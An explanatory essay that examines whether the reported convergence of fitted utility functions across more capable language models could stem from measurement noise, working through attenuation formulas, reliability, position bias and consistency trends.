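# Response noise and the measured similarity of preferences across language models

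## What did the 2025 study of model preferences find, and what is the objection?

Researchers study the preferences of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much as economists and psychologists study those of people. They ask for choices and look for a pattern in the answers. If the choices are consistent enough, researchers can summarize them by giving each outcome a single number, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the model tends to pick. Economists call such a set of numbers a utility function. The term describes a pattern of choices and does not imply feelings or consciousness.

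In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utility functions to about two dozen models and reported that more capable models had more similar utilities. The group, based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, named this effect utility convergence. If the effect is real, companies that train their models separately are producing models with much the same values, including some that nobody chose.

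Differences in response noise could also explain the finding, without any change in preferences. More capable models also answer these questions more consistently, so their utilities are measured with less noise. Two lists of utilities will correlate more highly when they are less noisy, even if the underlying preferences are no more similar.

### From a single choice to 500 utilities

Every measurement in the study starts from a forced-choice comparison, in which the model has to choose between two outcomes. The prompt presents the options as observations about the world and includes the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must answer with only "A" or "B". The outcomes are short sentences that vary widely in importance, and the list includes "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth.

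The version of *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later in 2025 gives an example in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car. It answered "A" both when the money came first and when the car came first. A researcher who asked only once would have recorded a preference for whichever option came first.

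The researchers put each comparison in both orders, collect ten answers in each, and pool the 20. When GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it picks "A" every time, so each option wins ten times and the estimated probability of choosing the money is 0.5. In either order, GPT-4o prefers $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. Because the tie at $3,000 falls between those two results, the researchers interpret the constant "A" as indifference.

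A random utility model turns such probabilities into utilities. It gives each outcome a number and converts differences between numbers into choice probabilities. The study uses the version that bears the name of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Here the utility of an outcome $o$ varies from one answer to the next around a mean $\mu_o$, with variance $\sigma_o^2$, along a bell curve. The model picks $x$ over $y$ whenever the utility of $x$ happens to come out higher, and the probability of that is

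$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If both variances are 0.5, the denominator is 1. A choice probability of 0.5 then implies that the two means are equal, as with the car and the $3,000. A probability of 0.8 implies that they are 0.84 apart, and 0.95 implies that they are 1.64 apart.

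The other common random utility model, Bradley-Terry, replaces the bell curve with a logistic one, $P(x \succ y) = 1/(1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))})$. It has no separate variance for each outcome, which makes the algebra easier.

The fitting procedure searches for the means and variances whose predicted probabilities come closest to the observed ones across all comparisons at once. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues presented each model with 8,965 of them, about 7%. Each outcome appears in about 36 comparisons on average. After a random first round, the procedure favours pairs whose current estimated utilities are close and outcomes that have had few comparisons so far, because those answers are expected to be the most informative.

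The fit gives each of the 500 outcomes a mean and a variance, 1,000 parameters in all. The means are the model's fitted utilities, and the convergence result comes from comparing them across models.

### The convergence result

Two models yield two lists of 500 numbers, $u$ and $v$. The study measures their likeness by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}},$$

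which is 1 for lists that are exactly proportional, 0 for lists with no overall tendency to agree or disagree, and −1 for exact opposites. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation follows the same recipe after one extra step: subtract from each list its own average. If both lists already average zero, that is, if they are centred, cosine similarity and correlation are the same number.

The extra step matters because the zero point of a Thurstone fit is a convention. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change any predicted probability. But adding 10 to every entry in two unrelated lists of ordinary-sized values raises their cosine similarity close to 1, while leaving their correlation unchanged. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a later paper that fits Thurstone utilities to forced choices, explicitly centres its lists at zero. Mazeika and colleagues call their cosine similarities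 correlations, which is accurate for centred lists.

The researchers order the models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects that they use to measure capability, and plot the similarity of every pair's preferences as a coloured matrix. Similarity is low among the weakest models and fairly high among the strongest. The researchers don't quantify the rise, writing only that the correlations "increase substantially with scale".

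For a second plot, the study groups each model with the four others closest to it in MMLU score and computes the standard deviation of the five models' utilities for each outcome. The average of these standard deviations falls as MMLU score rises, with a correlation of −97.6%.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring groups share most of their members. The points on the plot are therefore far from independent, and the overlap smooths the trend. The second plot also adds less to the first than one might suppose. For two lists that are centred and scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the average squared gap between them is $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is their correlation. So on a common scale, whatever raises the correlations also shrinks the spread.

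The number of models behind the result differs between parts of the paper. The main text of both the preprint and the NeurIPS version reports 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. An appendix to the NeurIPS version lists 33 chat models used for "most experiments", 28 of them open. The similarity matrix has labels for 21 models, 18 open ones from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families and three from OpenAI. It omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, the other two proprietary models in the appendix.

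The plotted evidence for convergence consists of 210 pairs drawn from only 21 models, all released in 2024 or earlier by four developers. Three of the six models with the highest MMLU scores belong to the Llama 3 series, so some of the similarity among the highest-scoring models may be due to their being from the same family.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that pre-training data drives the convergence. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, and larger models learn more from them. Other research had suggested that large models represent facts about the world in similar ways, and the researchers propose that the same may be true of how models represent what is good or bad. They call this a hypothesis, and their convergence analysis does not vary the training data. All the models are chat models, which developers train further to behave as assistants, so similar methods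 at that later stage could produce much the same pattern.

The researchers also acknowledge a difficulty in comparing utilities across models. The prompt sets no common starting point, so each model relies on its own beliefs about the current state of the world. A model that believes cancer is already cured may give a low utility to news of a cure, even if it values health as much as any other model. Mazeika and colleagues report that this distorts the results little in practice, but they say a common baseline would help the convergence analysis in particular. Repeating the questions would not remove the problem, because a mistaken belief produces the same answer each time.

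### The objection

Response noise is variation in a model's answers that would not recur if someone measured the same preferences again. Suppose two hypothetical models, P and Q, have identical preferences. Both prefer an apartment to a horse, a horse to a kayak, and so on. Both also give noisy answers, so the ranking fitted to each model's answers has a few neighbouring outcomes in the wrong order. The outcomes below come from the study, but the numbers are invented.

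| Outcome | Tastes shared by P and Q | Fitted utilities, P | Fitted utilities, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A furnished apartment in New York | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A horse | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A kayak | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 terabytes of cloud storage | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| $10 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Each column averages zero and its squares add up to 10, so the correlation between P and Q is the sum of the products divided by 10, or (2 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 2)/10 = 0.6. This is the observed correlation, computed from the data. The true correlation, which the two models would show without noise, is 1. If both models answered carefully, their lists would match and the observed correlation would rise from 0.6 to 1. A chart of similarity against carefulness would then show the models converging, even though their preferences had not changed.

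The size of the drop is partly luck with five outcomes but predictable with 500. It depends on reliability, the share of the variance in a model's fitted utilities that would reappear in a new replicate (a repeat of the measurement with fresh samples, another option order or another wording). Reliability is 1 for a list that comes out the same every time and 0 for one produced by coin flips. If the errors of two models are independent, noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two models with identical tastes would show a correlation of about 0.5 if both had a reliability of 0.5, and about 0.95 if both had a reliability of 0.95.

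The objection is that weak models may be in the same position as P and Q. Its main premise is Mazeika and colleagues' own finding that answers grow more consistent as MMLU scores rise. Using MMLU strengthens the objection slightly because the test has lettered options, so a model that handles them badly will tend to score lower and also give erratic answers to preference questions. However, sampling 20 answers to each question averages out much of the random error. For noise to matter much, the weak models' answers must be very random, or their errors must be of a kind that repeated sampling doesn't remove.

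The objection does not undermine the finding that the strongest models have closely similar preferences, because independent errors make two long lists of preferences look less alike, not more. Nor does careful answering force lists to agree. When the researchers had a model answer in the role of various American politicians, the lists for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The dispute is over why measured similarity rises with model strength: weak models may really have different preferences from strong ones, or their errors may only make it look that way.

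Reliability also depends on what changes between repeated measurements. A preference list can be almost perfectly repeatable under forced choice and still disagree with the list from another method. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) tested eight models on the same outcomes with five instruments. Forced choice agreed almost perfectly (0.99) with the models' own predictions of what they would choose. Its correlations with two instruments of a different family, which the paper calls ramps, were −0.29 and 0.01.

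Of the preference signal specific to a model, 87.6% changed with the instrument used to measure it, compared with an average of 27.8% in simulated studies where the instrument made no difference. Even if noise did not contribute to the convergence reported in 2025, that convergence has so far been shown only in forced-choice answers.

### An early version, and the replies to it

A reader of the preprint raised a similar objection in the online discussion that followed. The reader guessed that even small models imitate the preferences of an assistant character, and that models do not develop preferences as they grow. In this view, the questioning works better on large models and returns mostly noise from small ones.

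The reader's guess concerns the emergence of preferences, the study's other main claim, and the reader did not extend it to convergence. Extending it requires one more assumption, that small models imitate roughly the same character as large ones. If they do, the models' true preferences were similar from the start, and the models would appear to converge as the noise faded.

One reply was that the study's evidence from inside the networks refutes the guess. Mazeika and colleagues had trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome as the model read it. The probes did little better than chance in small models but came close to the accuracy of the ordinary fit in large ones. According to this reply, if small models had settled preferences, a probe should have found them.

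The critic replied that a larger network offers more possible probes from which to pick the best, so one would have to show that probes for preferences improve faster with size than probes for other things. The defender saw no need for this, since the usual explanation for why probes work better on larger models is that those models have better representations.

The probes cannot show whether a model that answers erratically has stable preferences. The researchers train them on the same disputed forced-choice answers and score them by how well they predict those answers. If a small model answers erratically, its probe will score near chance even if the model has stable preferences.

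Other readers complained that an option's position sometimes affected the answer more than its content did. The researchers attributed this to indifference, as in the example of the car and the $3,000. Another defender argued that order effects also contribute to the variance of utilities, and that the study shows this variance falling as models grow. But the plot cited for this, which uses groups of five neighbouring models, shows how far apart different models are. That distance combines real differences in preference with measurement error, and its decline is what the objection is meant to explain.

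## How does noise lower the correlation between two models' utilities?

Measurement error can reduce a true correlation of 1 to an observed 0.5, an effect statisticians call attenuation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the rule for this effect in 1904, in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*, because measurement error weakened the correlations that psychologists found between human traits. The rule follows from a few lines of algebra, but some of its assumptions may not hold for language models.

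### Deriving the formula

Take one model's fitted utilities, $u_1$ to $u_{500}$, and another's, $v_1$ to $v_{500}$. Each is the sum of a true value and an error:

$$u_i = t_i + e_i, \qquad v_i = s_i + f_i.$$

The true value $t_i$ is the average that $u_i$ would approach over endless replicates, and the error $e_i$ is the difference between this one measurement and $t_i$. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) uses the same definition for any number that researchers compute from a trained model, such as the difficulty of a training example. "True" here means only repeatable, so if every replicate contains the same misleading phrase, the phrase's effect is part of the true value.

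The derivation assumes that each model's errors are unrelated to the true values of both models and to the other model's errors. The errors need not follow a bell curve or be equally large for every outcome.

Write Var for the variance of a list across the 500 outcomes, and Cov for the covariance of two lists, which is the average product of their deviations from their own means. The variance of the first model's fitted utilities is

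$$\mathrm{Var}(u) = \mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(t,e) = \mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e).$$

The covariance term is zero because the errors are unrelated to the true values. Noise has made the list more spread out. Multiplying out the covariance of the two models' lists gives four terms:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u,v) = \mathrm{Cov}(t,s) + \mathrm{Cov}(t,f) + \mathrm{Cov}(e,s) + \mathrm{Cov}(e,f) = \mathrm{Cov}(t,s).$$

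The three terms in the covariance that contain an error average out to zero, because each multiplies an error by something unrelated to it, and such products are positive about as often as negative. Errors do increase the variance, because an error multiplied by itself is never negative.

A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the two variances. Noise leaves the top of that fraction alone and enlarges the bottom:

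$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t,s)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(f)}}.$$

The reliability of the first list is the true share of its variance, $R_u = \mathrm{Var}(t)/(\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e))$, and $R_v$ is the same share for the second. The true correlation is $\rho = \mathrm{Cov}(t,s)/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(t)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}$. Substituting both gives Spearman's result:

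$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{R_u R_v}.$$

The errors cancel exactly only on average. Two unrelated lists of five numbers typically correlate by chance at about 0.5, positive or negative, but for lists of 500 numbers this falls to about 0.045. The formula should therefore be accurate to within a few hundredths for lists as long as those in the 2025 study.

When a model guesses on some questions, its fitted utilities vary more from one replicate to the next, relative to their range, which lowers their correlation with another model's utilities. Guessing also moves the model's choice probabilities closer to 0.5 than its preferences warrant. This can compress the fitted utilities, but compressing them all by the same factor doesn't change the correlation.

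### A constant true correlation that looks like convergence

Suppose, in an invented example, that the true utilities of every pair of models, weak or strong, have a correlation of 0.8. Weak models have a reliability of 0.3, medium-strength models 0.6 and strong models 0.95. For simplicity, let each model's true utilities have a variance of 1, so that the covariance between any two models' true utilities is also 0.8.

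| Pair | Reliability of each model | Variance due to noise | Total variance | Covariance | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 0.3 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Two middling models | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Two strong models | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.8 | 0.76 |

The observed correlation more than triples, although the preferences are equally similar in all three rows. Pairs from different levels fall in between, at 0.34 for a weak and a middling model, 0.43 for a weak and a strong one, and 0.60 for a middling and a strong one. In a coloured matrix of these numbers, with the models in order of capability, similarity would rise steadily from one corner to the other. Mazeika and colleagues published a matrix with the same general pattern.

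More careful measurement would have the same effect. If researchers repeated the whole procedure several times and averaged the results, the variance due to noise would shrink in proportion to the number of repetitions. Li and Ni give the standard formula for the reliability of an average over $K$ replicates, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

$$R_K = \frac{K R_1}{1 + (K-1)R_1}.$$

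Four replicates would raise the weak models' reliability from 0.3 to 0.63 and their observed correlation from 0.24 to 0.51. About 44 replicates would raise the correlation to 0.76, matching that of the strong models. Collecting more replicates would therefore make the models appear to converge.

The fitting procedure returns a list of utilities even when reliability is zero. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to a simulated model that answered "A" or "B" by coin flip. These utilities predicted new choices correctly 50.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices. Utilities fitted to coin flips would have a correlation near zero with any other list, including one from a second coin-flipping model.

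Real convergence could also produce exactly the same matrix. Suppose models answer with no noise, and each model's utilities combine a component common to all models with stable tastes unrelated to any other model's. If the common component accounts for 24% of the variance in weak models, 48% in middling ones and 76% in strong ones, every correlation matches the noisy example, including the 0.43 between a weak and a strong model. No table of correlations between models can separate the two explanations, however many models it includes, because these separate tastes enter the algebra in the same way as errors. Measuring the same models again could separate them, because only the tastes would recur.

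### Why the spread among neighbouring models adds little

The link between spread and correlation also holds for more than two lists, including those from the groups of five models in the study's second convergence plot. If $k$ lists are each standardised to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the variance across the models for each outcome equals the average of the $k$ squared utilities minus the square of the average utility.

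Now average over all outcomes. The squared utilities average 1, because each list has a variance of 1. What remains is the variance of the average list. That equals the sum of all the entries in the models' correlation matrix divided by $k^2$. The matrix has $k$ ones on its diagonal and $k(k-1)$ other entries, whose mean is the average correlation $\bar r$. The variance of the average list is therefore $(1+(k-1)\bar r)/k$, and

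$$\text{average variance across models} = 1 - \frac{1+(k-1)\bar r}{k} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\bar r).$$

With five models, the average variance is $0.8(1-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation. Because the average correlation determines the average variance, the second plot is not separate evidence for convergence.

The study averages standard deviations rather than variances, though, which loosens the link slightly. The average standard deviation can't exceed the square root of the average variance. For groups of five models, it is about 6% lower if the differences between models follow a bell curve of the same width for every outcome. The gap grows if models agree closely about some outcomes and differ widely about others. The second plot therefore depends partly on how unevenly the disagreement is spread across outcomes, which the correlations leave out, but this unevenness has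 no obvious bearing on whether noise produced the trend.

All this assumes that the utilities were on a standard scale. Mazeika and colleagues describe their fitting procedure step by step but don't mention standardisation. The choice probabilities don't determine the scale either, because doubling all the means and standard deviations in a Thurstone fit leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The scale therefore depends on a convention in the fitting code, which the researchers have released.

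A robustness check in the paper gives weak evidence that its utilities are standardised. The researchers drew random utilities from a bell curve between −3 and 3, a range they say matches their real results. Five hundred draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 would cover about that range, but other conventions could give a similar range for the models they happened to check.

Standardising the lists changes the spread across models but not the correlations, because changing the scale of a list has no effect on its correlation with another. For lists that are centred but not standardised, the average variance across models is $(k-1)/k$ times the difference between the mean variance of the lists and their mean covariance. If the lists are not centred either, differences between their averages add to it. Typical spread is the square root of the average variance. The table applies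 both versions to the invented models, in groups of five at the same level.

| Group of five | Mean correlation | Typical spread, standardised | Typical spread, not standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| Middling | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Strong | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Without standardisation, the spread falls by more than two-thirds, again with no change in preferences. The noise keeps its full size because the noisy lists are not scaled back down to a variance of 1.

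Another convention would push the spread across models in the opposite direction. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which uses the study's method to compare versions of a model, fixes the standard deviation of every outcome at 1 and varies only the means. A choice probability of 0.55 then implies a gap of 0.18 between two means, and one of 0.95 implies a gap of 2.33. The more consistently a model chooses, the farther apart its utilities are. If the utilities within each list had a standard deviation of 0.3 for five weak models and 2 for five strong ones, the typical spread would rise from 0.23 to 0.88 even as the mean correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

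If Mazeika and colleagues had used that convention, the fall in their plot would be more impressive, because the models would have had to agree more closely even as their scales widened. On a standard scale, the fall mostly repeats the information in the correlations. On a scale where noise inflates the lists, it exaggerates the agreement that the correlations measure. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by standardising each list before computing the spread, but they would then have little reason to plot the spread.

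### The trend and the level

Neither reliability can exceed 1, so the factor $\sqrt{R_u R_v}$ can't either, and independent noise can only move a correlation towards zero. When the observed correlation is positive, the true one is therefore at least as high, apart from chance differences of a few hundredths. For example, two strong models with an observed correlation of 0.76 have a true correlation of at least 0.76, subject to those same chance differences.

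A low observed correlation is much less informative than a high one. If two weak models correlate at 0.24, their true correlation could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1. It would be 0.8 if both models had a reliability of 0.3, but only 0.3 if both had a reliability of 0.8. In the second case, most of the rise in correlation from weak to strong models would be real.

The objection therefore concerns only the trend with capability. Noise can explain the whole trend only if the reliabilities of weak and strong models differ by the same ratio as their observed correlations, as 0.3 and 0.95 do in the example. If they differ by less, noise explains part of the rise and the rest is convergence.

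Anyone who fully accepts the objection must also accept that weak models resemble one another about as closely as strong ones do, which would be a surprising finding. Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute the similarity among larger models to their training data. On the noise account, the smallest models already share that similarity, so any explanation would have to start with what those models have in common.

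Worries that many companies' models share values nobody chose depend mainly on how high the correlation between their utilities is. If strong models agree closely, whether their predecessors disagreed matters less to those worries. The trend in the correlation matters more for predictions, because convergence that is still under way might continue in future models, whereas a rise caused by falling noise has to stop once the answers are consistent.

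### When two models make the same errors

Everything so far requires the errors of one model to be unrelated to those of the other. If they are related, $\mathrm{Cov}(e,f)$ no longer vanishes and the formula gains a term:

$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{R_u R_v} + c\,\sqrt{(1-R_u)(1-R_v)},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the two models' errors. Shared errors can push the observed correlation above the true one. Li and Ni warn of this for two scores taken from the same training run, because both contain that run's noise.

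If errors correlate at 0.5 for every pair in the example, the weak models' observed correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.59, because 70% of their variance is noise and half of that noise is now shared. The strong models' correlation rises only from 0.76 to about 0.79, so the trend is flatter. If the errors correlated at 0.8, as the true utilities do, all pairs would show 0.8 and there would be no trend. Noise can therefore explain a steep rise only if the weak models err in different ways.

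The extra term can add at most 0.05 for two models with a reliability of 0.95, but reliability covers only what changes between replicates, so the conclusion about the level could still depend on how the question is worded. Suppose that asking which "state of the world" a model prefers steers every model towards news of global importance and away from personal gifts. If all replicates use that phrase, the steering recurs each time and becomes part of every model's true values, which raises $\rho$ itself while the reliabilities stay high. A high correlation between strong models would then reflect a real similarity in how they answer that question, but some of it could disappear under a different one.

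## Where does the noise come from, and does it fall as models improve?

A model's fitted utilities can differ between two replicates for several reasons, and asking the same questions more often removes only some of them. Each answer is partly random. The model may also give unusual answers in response to a particular pair of outcomes or a phrase in the prompt, or tend to choose whichever option comes first. The procedure that picks the pairs may also pick different ones in each replicate.

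| Source of noise | More answers to the same prompts | More pairs | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of answers | Helps | Helps | Helps, through the extra answers |
| Quirks on particular pairs | No effect | Helps | Helps only if the quirk depends on the wording |
| Adaptive choice of pairs | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Reactions to the wording | No effect | No effect | Helps |
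| Position bias | Helps, if both orders appear equally often | Helps, on the same condition | Helps only if a new layout weakens the bias |

### What varies from one measurement to the next

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues kept the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities, at 1.0, which leaves them unchanged. If a model's chance of choosing a horse over a kayak is 0.5, the share of horses in 20 answers has a standard error of 0.11, and if the chance is 0.95, the standard error is 0.05. Four times as many answers would halve either figure. With open models, researchers can avoid this error by reading the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" directly.

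The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini hardly changed with temperature, with correlations above 0.99 between settings. GPT-4o's utilities were more sensitive to the number of answers per prompt. The researchers chose ten answers in each order and report that using more made little difference.

Quirks on particular pairs are harder to remove. Suppose a model's choices against other outcomes rank a horse well above a kayak, but it picks the kayak when the two are compared directly. Asking about that pair 2,000 times would only measure the quirk more precisely. A random utility model has no term for such quirks, so the fit spreads the discrepancy over the utilities of both outcomes. Comparing each outcome with more alternatives helps because the quirks average out.

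Which outcomes are compared with each other depends on the adaptive procedure, which favours close matches. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues note in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that researchers recommend such methods for their efficiency. Mazeika and colleagues found that their adaptive method predicted choices more accurately than random selection with the same number of questions.

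The procedure also reduces reliability in some ways, though. The early estimates for an erratic model are mostly noise, so a second run would select quite different pairs and pick up different quirks. Comparing close neighbours also places an outcome more accurately relative to those neighbours than on the whole scale, because small errors add up along the chain from the worst outcome to the best. And since the procedure chooses pairs based on each model's own answers, different models face different questions. If two models share a quirk about the horse and the kayak, it may affect only one of their lists. This makes the models' errors less likely to match, and noise lowers a correlation most when the errors don't match.

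Wording is a separate problem, because every answer in the main experiment comes from the same prompt. Mazeika and colleagues tested other versions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos and odd capitalization, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, rephrased the question, and placed it within software-engineering text. The utilities correlated highly across these versions. One reader of the preprint made a larger change, rewriting the prompt to explain how the study interprets the question. GPT-4o-mini's utilities for cash prizes then fell relative to its utilities for saved lives.

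If each weak model reacts to a phrase in its own way, these reactions lower the correlations between models just as random errors would, but collecting more answers does not remove the effect. Researchers would have to try new wordings to find out how much of a weak model's list depends on the phrase.

Asking in both orders stops position bias from favouring either outcome, but the bias still shrinks the measured preference relative to the noise. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model assigns a horse a utility 1 higher than a kayak. Without position bias, it picks the horse 73% of the time. If whichever option comes first gains 3 in utility, the model picks the horse 98% of the time when it is listed first and 12% when it is listed second, for an average of 55%. The preference has shrunk from 23 percentage points above even to 5, while the standard error over 20 answers has fallen only from 10 points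 to 5.5, so the preference is now about the same size as the noise. More answers would recover the preference, if the model has one at all (Mazeika and colleagues interpret constant "A" answers as indifference).

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead randomize the order of the options and add a constant to the Bradley-Terry model for bias toward one position, so that they can estimate this bias separately from the utilities. This works well if the bias is about equally strong for every pair.

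### Why weak preferences give unreliable utilities

All random utility models measure preferences relative to the randomness in the answers. To see this in the Bradley-Terry model, write the utilities as tastes $a$ multiplied by a consistency factor $\lambda$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(a_x-a_y)}}.$$

The choices determine only the product $\lambda a$. A model with strong tastes that answers carelessly can have the same choice probabilities as a model with mild tastes that answers carefully, and we can't distinguish them by collecting more choices of the same kind. Consumer-choice researchers call this the scale problem. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993), Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned that it can make two groups seem to have different tastes when they differ only in how randomly they choose.

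The scale problem matters here because a small $\lambda$ shrinks the utilities but not the sampling error, so the error is larger relative to the differences between outcomes. Without sampling error, scale wouldn't matter, since multiplying a whole list of utilities by a constant doesn't change its correlation with another list.

An example shows by how much. Suppose a model gives 200 independent answers about each outcome, and the rivals' utilities are already known. Bradley-Terry utilities are in units of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing an outcome and the chance of rejecting it. For $n$ answers with a choice probability near $p$, the standard error of the outcome's utility is

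$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

If preferences are weak, $p$ is close to 0.5 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the model picks the better of two typical outcomes about 54% of the time. The true variance is then 0.01 and the error variance 0.02, which gives a reliability of 0.01/0.03, or about 0.33.

If every utility were ten times as large, the ranking would not change, but the true variance would rise to 1. The standard error would also rise, to about 0.17, because many choices would be lopsided, and lopsided choices make the exact size of a utility gap harder to estimate. Reliability would nevertheless be about 0.97. Two models with identical tastes would then have an observed correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.33 at the original scale.

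Enough extra answers would make up for weak preferences. The model with a standard deviation of 0.1 would need about 13,000 independent answers per outcome, instead of 200, to reach a reliability of 0.97.

### How many answers did the 2025 study collect?

Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers on each of 8,965 pairs, or 179,300 answers per model. Each answer compares two of the 500 outcomes, so there are about 717 answers per outcome, more than three times as many as in the example. But those answers come from only about 36 pairs, and answers about the same pair share any effects specific to that pair. If these effects account for most of the noise, the 717 answers provide little more information about an outcome than 36 answers would, one from each pair.

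The table gives the reliability for both numbers and for the 200 answers in the example, assuming that the utilities follow a bell curve and that each outcome is compared with randomly chosen others whose utilities are known. In practice the researchers must also estimate those utilities and a variance for every outcome, which makes the errors somewhat larger.

| Standard deviation of true utilities (log-odds) | 36 independent answers | 200 independent answers | 717 independent answers |
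|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If random sampling were the only source of error, the right-hand column would apply and the noise objection would be weak. With 717 answers, reliability would fall to 0.3 only if the true utilities had a standard deviation of about 0.05. A model that indifferent would pick the better of two typical outcomes only about 52% of the time. Some of the smallest models may be that indifferent, but sampling error could not explain much of the difference between a middling model and a strong one.

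Quirks in the answers to particular pairs could lower reliability further. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-odds for each pair differ from the model's prediction by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaged over 36 pairs, these quirks add an error variance of about 0.007 per outcome, slightly more than the 0.0056 from random sampling. If the true utilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, reliability falls from 0.64 to 0.44. An unlimited number of answers about the same pairs would raise it only to 0.59.

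That ceiling could explain why adding answers beyond ten per order changed the utilities so little. Extra answers to the same prompts don't reduce error that comes from the pairs or the wording, so the utilities can stop changing while that error remains. The researchers instead took the result as a sign that ten answers were enough.

### Do more capable models answer more consistently?

Mazeika and colleagues report three trends as MMLU scores rise. Models become more decisive, meaning that they give a larger average share of their answers to the favoured outcome in each pair. Their fitted utilities predict held-out choices better. They also produce fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers the horse to the kayak, the kayak to the cloud storage, and the cloud storage to the horse. The researchers put the chance of a cycle below 1% for the largest models. GPT-4o's rate may be higher,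 although it has the highest MMLU score in the similarity matrix. The NeurIPS version gives the logarithm of its cycle rate as −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10.

The researchers write that position bias also becomes rare in larger models, though even the best still show it on close comparisons, where GPT-4o tends to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to choose "B".

Wang and colleagues found similar trends with different models and questions. They tested 20 models from ten developers, mostly newer than those in the 2025 study. They measured capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score, because many of the models score close to the maximum on MMLU. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and most of the questions were real ones from Quora. In another, they chose between professional tasks from GDPval,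 an OpenAI benchmark. After choosing, a model had to answer the question or start on the task.

On the Quora questions, the index correlated at −0.67 with the logarithm of the cycle rate and at 0.51 with preference strength, the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 0.5. On the professional tasks, the index correlated at 0.55 with preference strength. The trends are clear but loose, and some weaker models are more consistent than some stronger ones.

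The cycle counts also partly reflect position bias, because Wang and colleagues count cycles in the raw choices, before any correction for position. They place the options in random order, so a model that always chose the first option would produce cycles in about a quarter of all triplets, the same rate as choosing at random. When they excluded the models with the strongest bias, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models, and the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.13). On the professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25 among 13 models (p = 0.42).

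Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, arguing that cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for a study of coherence, but the cause matters for the noise objection. Their fitted utilities exclude the constant part of the position bias, so cycles caused by that part overstate the error remaining in the utilities. The trend in preference strength is better evidence for judging the objection because they compute it from those corrected utilities.

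Their design also gives much less information about each item than the 2025 study did. Each Quora question appears in nine pairs. With one answer per pair, the standard error of a question's utility would be at least 0.67 in log-odds, before the mild shrinkage towards zero that their fit applies. Errors of that size spread the fitted utilities and make even a random responder seem to have some preferences. They inflate apparent preference strength proportionally most for models with weak preferences, so they probably flatten the trend in strength.

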